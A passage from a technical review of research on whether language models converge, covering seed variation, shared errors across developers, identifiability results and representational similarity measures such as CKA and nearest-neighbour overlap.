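Other results at about this size show that seeds still differ considerably. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Their perplexity, a measure of average predictive fit, is relatively stable, but their accuracy on most benchmarks varies greatly, even when only the initial weights change. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text influence Pythia-160M at each stage of training, and finds that changing the data order makes somewhat more difference than changing the initial weights.

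Seeds can also be told apart when their predictions differ only slightly, so telling them apart is a very weak test of how distinct they are. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could identify which of several models had written a text, even when the models differed only in seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces one such fingerprint to the initial weights, which give each seed slight preferences for certain tokens that remain detectable throughout training. Small differences add up over a long text. If two seeds differ by 0.085 nats per token, then 100 tokens provide 8.5 nats of evidence on average, which gives someone who knows both distributions odds of roughly 5,000 to 1 on which seed wrote the text.

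### Outcomes that split into two groups

An average can also be misleading when seeds fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At the smallest sizes, every seed failed. At three layers, a group of successful seeds appeared abruptly alongside the failing ones, and at the largest sizes most seeds succeeded.

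They found a similar split in pretrained models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times, then continued training on news text mixed with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. The 0.5B models formed two groups by accuracy. One group stayed near 0 per cent because its models never learned to answer in the right format, and the other reached at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around 25 per cent or higher, but they also split when the mix contained fewer questions, so their agreement here may not reflect convergence with size. The 80 versions also started with the same pretrained values in all their other layers, so they are less independent than models trained from scratch with different seeds.

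In another experiment, seeds differed more in the larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary ("Will the dog that can swim bark?"), while a simpler rule moves the first one ("Can the dog that swim will bark?"). With three layers, most seeds scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the simpler rule.

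Agreement between seeds therefore need not rise steadily with model size. Seeds can agree when a task is too hard for all of them, disagree when only some learn it, and agree again once nearly all do. Whether a larger model's seeds agree more than a smaller model's depends on where the two sizes fall in this sequence, which differs from task to task. Training loss is also a poor guide to whether seeds will disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss across the 80 Qwen runs had a single smooth peak, although the runs' MMLU results fell into separate groups.

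### Errors shared by models from different developers

None of these studies compares models from different developers. Multiple-choice benchmarks allow such comparisons because they don't require a shared tokenizer. But accurate models agree on many questions just by being right. Two models with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors would both be right on 81 per cent of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA:

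κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is this chance for two independent models that put the same average probability on correct answers and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

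The score partly reflects confidence. If two identical models always give a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so their score is 0. If they instead put all their probability on one answer and are right 70 per cent of the time, their score is 1. Models that only become more confident can therefore appear to converge. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

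*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using only the chosen answers. Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for these factors. On HELM, the regression predicts 74 per cent agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 per cent for two that are each one standard deviation below.

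More recent models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reports a mean error correlation of 0.38 for 15 leading models on hard questions. All 15 were wrong on 3 per cent of these questions, six times as many as expected from the pairwise correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) has models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlate at 0.42, about the same as those of two Gemini models (0.40), but the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one is only 0.07.

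Shared errors can have causes other than shared mechanisms. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and better models may rule out the implausible ones and choose the same wrong option from those that remain. Benchmarks also contain mistakes in their answer keys. Suppose 3 per cent of a key's answers are wrong, and all good models give the true answer to those questions. These answers would be marked as errors, and would make up 7.5 per cent of all errors for a model that scores 60 per cent, but 30 per cent for one that scores 90 per cent. Agreement on errors would then rise with accuracy even if nothing else made the models' errors more alike.

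Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

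The accuracy results are still reasonable evidence that the outputs of better models are converging across developers, which is comparison A applied to outputs. They are not evidence about C, because none of these studies measures agreement between two seeds of a small model on the same scale. The κ of 0.5 between Pythia seeds can't serve as the missing baseline because it comes from different questions and a different formula.

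### From similar predictions to similar representations

It is tempting to infer from all this that models with similar predictions are also similar inside. For exactly equal predictions, the inference is partly valid. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models of the form

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

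where *f*(*x*) is the final-layer representation of the context *x*, *g*(*y*) is a vector for the possible next token *y*, and the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. Standard language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities for every context and token, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's final representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems, because the outputs determine the representation up to a known class of changes.

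No two seeds give identical probabilities, and the guarantee breaks down for predictions that are merely close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose final representations are far from any linear match. Their construction works as follows:

1. Take a model whose token vectors *g*(*y*) all have length ρ, and in which every context's representation points most nearly towards the vector of its most likely token.
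2. Build a second model by shuffling which token gets which vector.
3. Move each context's representation along with its most likely token, keeping the same length and the same angle to that token's vector.
4. Increase ρ. Both models become more certain of the same top token, so their predictions converge, while the representations stay as they are.

In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but linear similarity stayed at about 0.001 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match.

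The reason is that KL divergence weights each disagreement by the token's probability, so disagreements about unlikely tokens add little to it. Suppose two models both give the right token a probability of 0.999. One gives 0.0009 to a second token and 0.0001 to a third, and the other does the reverse. They disagree by a factor of nine about each of the two unlikely tokens, but the KL divergence is below 0.002. The final representation depends on the log probabilities, where a factor of nine is a large difference. Text often has only a few plausible next tokens, so two models can disagree this way about many unlikely tokens while the KL divergence stays low.

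The theorem shows that mismatched pairs exist, but training might never produce them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for real cases by repeatedly training an image classifier with two-dimensional representations. In one run the images of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses, although the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the two models' predictions were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so the pair isn't a natural example of the theorem.

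Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how differences in log probability vary across inputs and tokens, and prove that a small value does guarantee similar representations. The guarantee is weak in practice because, for representations with *M* dimensions, it is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2*M*), or 0.0005 for a model with 1,000 dimensions. Even their image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply.

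One experiment supports convergence with size. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds of small networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256, on an artificial classification task. The wider networks were closer to each other on the stricter distance, and their representations were more similar. These were toy networks of a single design, so the result supports comparison B only by analogy.

All of these results concern the final layer. Identical predictions guarantee little about earlier layers, as Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting models show. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

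## Comparing the geometry of representations

Models that make similar predictions can still differ widely in their earlier layers, so researchers also compare representations directly. The coordinates of these representations don't correspond between models of different sizes, or even between models that differ only in random seed. The usual solution is to run both models on the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

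The geometry of a representation is the pattern of similarities or distances between the vectors a model assigns to different inputs. For *n* inputs, these values form an *n* × *n* table with one entry for each pair. For 1,000 sentences, a model with 512 coordinates per vector and a model with 4,096 both produce a 1,000 × 1,000 table, so a researcher can compare the two tables entry by entry.

### Centered kernel alignment

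Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks by centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, take each model's vectors for the *n* inputs and subtract their mean. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the dot product of the first model's vectors for inputs *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ the same for the second model. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

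where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Rotating a model's representation space, renumbering its neurons or doubling all its activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching the space in one direction changes it. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a copy is identical except that one coordinate is multiplied by 100. The copy contains the same information, but its CKA with the original is only 0.10.

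A measure that ignored stretching couldn't tell models apart when tested on too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation with at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, provided the vectors are linearly independent. For example, such a measure couldn't distinguish between models with 4,096 coordinates using 1,000 sentences.

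They also tested the similarity measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. This held 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, and at most 15.1 per cent with measures based on canonical correlation.

### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

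Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the closest inputs. For each input *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in the first model and *B*ᵢ the set in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

The table works through an invented case with five words and *k* = 2. Model A has one coordinate and model B has two.

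| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamb | 0 | (0, 0) | goat, wolf | goat, wolf | 2 |
| goat | 1 | (1, 0) | lamb, wolf | lamb, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | (0, 3) | goat, lamb | lamb, goat | 2 |
| truck | 7 | (5, 0) | bus, wolf | bus, goat | 1 |
| bus | 9 | (5, 2) | truck, wolf | truck, goat | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.8. CKA for the same positions is 0.84. The mKNN score is less impressive than it looks because there are so few words. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here.

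CKA and mKNN can also disagree completely. Suppose 1,000 inputs form two distant clusters of 500, and both models produce the same clusters but arrange the inputs inside them in unrelated ways. CKA will be close to 1, because the distance between the clusters dominates the tables, but mKNN with *k* = 10 will be about 0.02. mKNN can also stay high while CKA falls. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all distances that preserves their order keeps every neighbour set intact and can still lower CKA. A finding that some models are "more similar" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names its measure.

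### Wider image networks

Before the current debate about language models, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio reported in 2018 that wider networks learn more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this with CKA a year later. Kornblith's group trained ten convolutional networks from different initial weights at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. All the networks had eight convolutional layers, and the widths differed only in the number of channels per layer. As width increased, CKA between networks with different seeds approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones.

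On this measure, then, the answer to comparison B was yes for image classifiers. Earlier studies using other measures had suggested that networks trained from different seeds have little in common in their intermediate layers, so the choice of measure was already affecting the result.

The similarity is also narrower than a CKA near 1 suggests. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from two seeds share mainly the directions in which activations vary most. In one of their networks, the shared part just before the output had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. CKA was similar when computed within each class, so the networks shared more than the distinctions between classes.

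In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformer encoders (the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence) on English-to-German translation. They could match corresponding layers across seeds with every measure they tried. All ten encoders were the same size, so the test doesn't show how size affects the match. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gave early evidence of differences between designs. It compared several kinds of recurrent network on three tasks, and their representations clustered by design under both CKA and a correlation-based measure.

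### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". This hypothesis is behind most current work. Its name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the models recover the real things that cast them.

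*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, distinguishes two readings of the convergence hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. The strong reading is that they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself, and the paper argues that the hypothesis lacks the criteria needed to support this stronger claim.

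Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made of discrete events. A contrastive learner, which is a model trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together, ends up with similarities equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))]

For example, if two events each occur in 1 per cent of time windows and occur together in 0.1 per cent, they occur together ten times as often as independent events would, and their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, pictures occur together as often as the corresponding words do, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on words arrive at the same similarities.

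The proof doesn't cover next-token prediction, and real observations are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which an image can't easily convey. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit convergence. Consistent with this, they found that language models' representations of longer, more detailed captions align better with vision models' representations of the images.

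### What the original evidence compares

Huh and colleagues ran two sets of comparisons of their own, and neither compares language models with each other.

One set of comparisons covers 78 vision models, grouped by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve. Within each group, mKNN was computed on 1,000 photographs, with *k* = 10. Models in the more capable groups were more alike, but the groups probably differ in more than ability. Sixty-one of the 78 models are ResNets, a convolutional design. Most of these were each trained on a different dataset, and many of the datasets consist of synthetic images. This training data may have made the models both weak and unlike one another.

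The other set compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision model receives each image and the language model its caption, and mKNN measures whether the same items are neighbours in both. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, but Huh and colleagues took the best score over all pairs, which raises the chance level. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

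The trend also depends on the measure. The first attempts, with CKA, showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. The trend became clearer as the comparison was restricted to fewer nearest neighbours. Each language model's vectors were averaged over all tokens of the caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal.

Huh and colleagues rely on earlier work for pairs of language models, such as a study that joined a text encoder trained in English to a decoder trained in French. Their own vision-to-language scores don't show how similar two language models are to each other. Two language models could each share 1.6 of ten neighbours with a vision model but have none in common with each other, because the shared neighbours may be different for each model. The language models they tested are also all Transformers. Their results are therefore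 at most indirect evidence on comparison A for language models.

### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence.

- More tasks: fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few. Predicting the next token of varied text amounts to many tasks at once, so broader training leaves fewer options.
- More capacity: if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to get close to it, even if their designs differ.
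- Simplicity bias: a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would allow more divergence. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks prefer simple solutions, and that this preference strengthens with size.

The capacity argument assumes one best representation, but Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting models show that a task can have two quite different solutions that work almost equally well. The simplicity argument has a different weakness, because what is simple may depend on the architecture. A Transformer can look up any earlier token directly, while Mamba has to keep what it needs in its running state. A growing preference for simplicity could therefore make models trained from different seeds more similar within each family without making the two families more similar to each other.

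Models may instead resemble one another because developers collect much of their training text from the same public web. Gröger and colleagues list the distribution of training data, scale and objective among the causes proposed in earlier work. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may also push developers towards similar models.

Training data clearly affects how similar two networks' representations are. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. But a vision model trained only on images still aligns somewhat with a language model, even though the two have no training examples in common. Shared data seems to help even here, since CLIP, a vision model trained with text, aligned better with language models than the other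 vision models did.

If the common data is responsible for the convergence, models trained on separate collections of text should keep different representations however large they become, whereas if size and breadth are responsible, their representations should converge anyway. The Pythia models can't be used to test this because they were all trained on one corpus.

### Linguistic signatures across families

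*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) directly compares language models from different architecture families. The paper has since been revised to include newer models and now covers 43, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They come from ten model series, such as Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. Seven of the series are Transformers, two are state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and one, RWKV-7, is a recurrent network.

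Two models can have similar geometry for different reasons, so Jalouzot and colleagues ask which properties of a sentence the geometry reflects. Their method has four steps:

1. Run each model on about 7,700 generated sentences, such as "The woman who the girl sees likes the queen", and record every layer's vector for the final full stop.
2. Measure the distances between the sentences' vectors in each layer.
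3. Fit a formula that predicts the ranking of these distances from 12 linguistic features, including the type of relative clause, the verb, and the number and gender of the nouns.
4. Shuffle one feature at a time and record how much worse the predictions become.

The resulting list of importances is the layer's linguistic signature. The method compares two whole models by aligning their sequences of signatures, so that similar layers match even at different depths.

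Models from the same series cluster together on a map of the results, even when their sizes differ greatly. A second analysis ranked the properties that predict the distance between two models' signatures. Release date came first and series second. Differences in parameter count, amount of training text and depth mattered less, and architecture class contributed little. A Transformer and a state-space model can therefore be about as similar as two Transformers from different series. This supports the claim that models converge across architectures, but the clustering by series is evidence against a common endpoint that all models approach as they grow.

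The second analysis doesn't directly test whether series converge with size. Its predictors are differences between two models, such as the difference in their parameter counts. That difference is zero for two 1B models from different series and also for two 14B models, so the analysis would treat both pairs alike even if the 14B models were much closer to each other. Trott's regression accounted for model size but not for the difference in size, so a regression that included both would answer comparison A more directly.

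Jalouzot and colleagues excluded Pythia-14M, 70M and 160M, three of the four sizes in Trott's study, because the 12 features hardly predicted the distances in them. They also used only one seed per model, so they can't compare the distances between series with the variation between seeds. Even in the models they kept, the fit is moderate. The correlation between predicted and actual distances peaks at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers and is around 0.2 near the input and output.

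Release date is a proxy for many things that changed together over the years, including model designs, training methods and data. For layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, the closest match in another series was a layer of Mamba-790M and the furthest was a layer of Qwen3-4B, even though Qwen3-4B is closer to Pythia in size and design. This fits the shared-data explanation, because Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile. However, it is a single suggestive example, since Jalouzot and colleagues did not include the content of the training data as a predictor.

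### Similarity before and after the decision

Usama and Chang (2026) studied larger models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 reasoning problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated part of the analysis with a 70B Llama and a 72B Qwen model. All the models are Transformers. They computed CKA between models from the vectors at the last token of each problem.

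Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier, reading the activations, could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

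The low score after the decision point is weaker evidence for this than it seems. CKA falls when one model stretches a direction that the other doesn't, even if a linear map connects their representations perfectly. Nielsen and colleagues discuss an identifiability result showing that, in the final layer, even models with identical predictions are guaranteed to match only up to such a map. Transformers also tend to have a few extreme activations, so Huh and colleagues capped large values before comparing models. The paper that reports the low score also gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in another analysis, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

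The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If convergence came from representing the world correctly, the opposite would be more likely. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. At the 70B scale the overall figures were 0.901 and 0.839, so there is little sign here that similarity grows with size.

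Usama and Chang also tested whether what the models share affects their answers. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct did so for another model with 66 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier used changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the problems tested. Because the classifier captured little shared information about correctness, this small effect is weak evidence about the rest of the representation.

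### What untrained models can show

In the same paper, untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were. Pairs of untrained models had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that training makes initially similar models diverge, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics.

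Untrained models probably get the high score because they all represent prompts as similar when the prompts share tokens. An untrained Transformer gives every token a random vector, and random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other. Its attention is spread almost evenly, so the vector at the last position contains roughly an average of the earlier tokens' vectors, and two prompts with more tokens in common have more similar averages. For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" share two words, and neither shares any with "a bus left". Every untrained model will produce roughly this pattern, whatever random numbers it starts with. Problems from the same benchmark also share a format and some of their wording, which would strengthen the effect.

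A high CKA between trained models is not by itself evidence that they have learned the same thing. A score of 0.8 after training could be lower than the score for untrained models of the same designs. Shuffling the inputs to correct for chance wouldn't reveal this, because untrained models already represent the same prompts as similar, and shuffling destroys that match.

Training may have replaced a similarity based on shared words with one based on meaning, rather than only removing similarity. A single score isn't enough to tell this apart from a remnant of the original similarity. The predictions of Pythia models trained from different seeds also start out fairly close, and their later divergence is not a loss of shared knowledge.

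Comparing trained models with untrained ones would help distinguish the two possibilities. If trained models only retained part of their initial resemblance, they should still look much like untrained models. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison for image networks and found that trained networks resembled each other far more than they resembled untrained ones, so training had created a new similarity in that case. Usama and Chang report no such comparison for language models. They also do not state which layers the figure of 0.612 covers, although their other averages for trained models mostly lie between 0.83 and 0.94. If that figure includes the layers after the decision point, those layers could account for much of the difference from the untrained score.

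The untrained baseline also doesn't settle whether trained models become more alike as they get larger. Large trained models could be more alike than small ones even if both are less alike than their untrained versions. To use the baseline for this question, researchers would need to compute it separately at each size, since the similarity between untrained models may also change with width and depth.

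## Whether geometric similarity still grows with size after correction for chance

Greater width and depth can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because the evidence for it compares small models with large ones, which are usually both wider and deeper. In 2026, four groups of researchers disputed how much of the reported growth in similarity with model size remains after correcting for chance. Nearly all their comparisons pair a language model with a vision model, so they are only indirect evidence about comparison A.

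### Why larger models score higher by chance

Two unrelated coordinates will still covary slightly in any finite sample. Gröger and colleagues calculate what this adds up to for two unrelated representations with *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ coordinates, all uncorrelated and with variance 1. Over *n* inputs, the squared covariances between the two sets of coordinates sum on average to

*d*ₓ · *d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1)

Each squared covariance is tiny, but the number of them grows with both models' widths. Two models with 1,000 coordinates each have a million pairs of coordinates, and with 1,024 inputs the squared covariances add up to about 978. CKA divides this sum by a measure of each model's own variation, which grows more slowly. If both models produce independent random vectors with *d* coordinates for *n* inputs, the CKA expected by chance is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 for 512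 coordinates, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real models have correlated coordinates, which lowers the chance level, but it still tends to rise with width.

Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of two representations with a shared signal, that the measured CKA tends to 1 as width grows, whatever the true value. With enough coordinates, the vectors for any two inputs are nearly at right angles in both representations. Each representation's table of similarities between inputs then has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so the two tables look alike.

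Greater depth can separately raise the reported similarity by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 144, just as a best-match score for attention heads rises with the number of candidates.

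Width affects neighbour overlap (mKNN) much less, because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. In Huh and colleagues' setting (*k* = 10, *n* = 1,024), that level is about 0.01 per pair of layers.

### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure they call null calibration. For the best score over all layers, it works as follows:

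1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, *s*.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the caption of a dog may now stand opposite a photograph of a bridge. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers again and keep the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Pool the shuffled values with *s*, sort them, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ.
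6. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

After the correction, a perfect match still scores 1 and a typical chance result scores 0. The calibrated score can fall even when the raw score rises. For example, if the raw score goes from 0.60 in a small model to 0.70 in a large one while the threshold goes from 0.50 to 0.65, the calibrated score drops from 0.20 to 0.14.

They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models (from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA series) with 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. A positive value means that more capable language models tend to be more similar to the vision models.

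| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction barely changes the trend in neighbour overlap, but it shrinks the trends in global measures, which use the distances or similarities between all inputs, by about half or more. A correlation of 0.45 still remains, and all 204 pairs are still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared the language models with video models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

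They conclude that models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two models can agree on every input's neighbours and still arrange the groups of neighbours differently.

Shuffling can't remove a similarity that comes from the inputs themselves, such as the one between untrained language models. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random vectors to pairs of unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But random vectors presumably have little structure for the networks to preserve, while captions have a lot, so this result doesn't replace a comparison with untrained language models.

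Their paper is the only peer-reviewed one of the four. It appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the three replies list no journal or conference.

### What happens with more inputs

Neighbour agreement has a different weakness. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours because the dataset contains nothing closer. Among 1,024 varied images, for example, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. With a million images, its nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model may be captions naming the same make of car. The two sets would then no longer overlap, though both are reasonable.

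To test this, Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B on increasingly large collections. With *k* = 10, overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When *k* was fixed at 1 per cent of the collection, overlap stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so they argue that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was agreement about broad categories.

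Whether alignment increases with capability also depends on *k*. Among a million items, better language models no longer aligned more closely with DINOv2 at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* was 1 per cent of the collection.

The trend also does not clearly continue in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items, fitted a line relating capability to alignment in the older models, and used it to predict alignment in the newer ones. When capability was measured by four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, *R*² was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average. With two measures closer to next-word prediction, *R*² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued. The test used a fixed set of vision models, which may limit how much alignment any language model can reach.

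Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were lowering alignment by writing longer ones for images from ImageNet. Alignment improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. Vision–language pairs reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models on the rank correlation between all pairwise distances, but 83 to 92 per cent on CKA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most, and vision and language models agree best on those.

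Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. If *k* stays at 10 while the collection grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the test depends on finer distinctions. They prove that the number of neighbours two models disagree on depends on how many inputs cross the neighbourhood's boundary when one model replaces the other. In their measurements on collections of 256 to 16,384 images, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 at *k* = 10. Overlap was nearly the same at *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 when each was the same share of its collection.

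This explains why the overlap collapses, and Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed *k* tests finer distinctions in a larger collection. The collapse is still evidence that vision and language models differ in detail, because two identical representations would agree at every scale. Both papers support setting *k* as a share of the collection and reporting overlap at several shares.

### Separating neighbours from distances

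The contrast between local and global measures may also be misleading because mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, not their distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. When one trend survives calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the cause. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and tries to separate the two.

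They needed a global measure that ignores distances, and they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all *n* inputs into one network with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For the five words in the earlier mKNN example, the trees are:

- Model A: lamb–goat, goat–wolf, truck–bus and wolf–truck.
- Model B: lamb–goat, lamb–wolf, truck–bus and goat–truck.

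The models share two of four links, so the score is 0.5. Changing the lengths of the links doesn't change the score as long as the trees stay the same.

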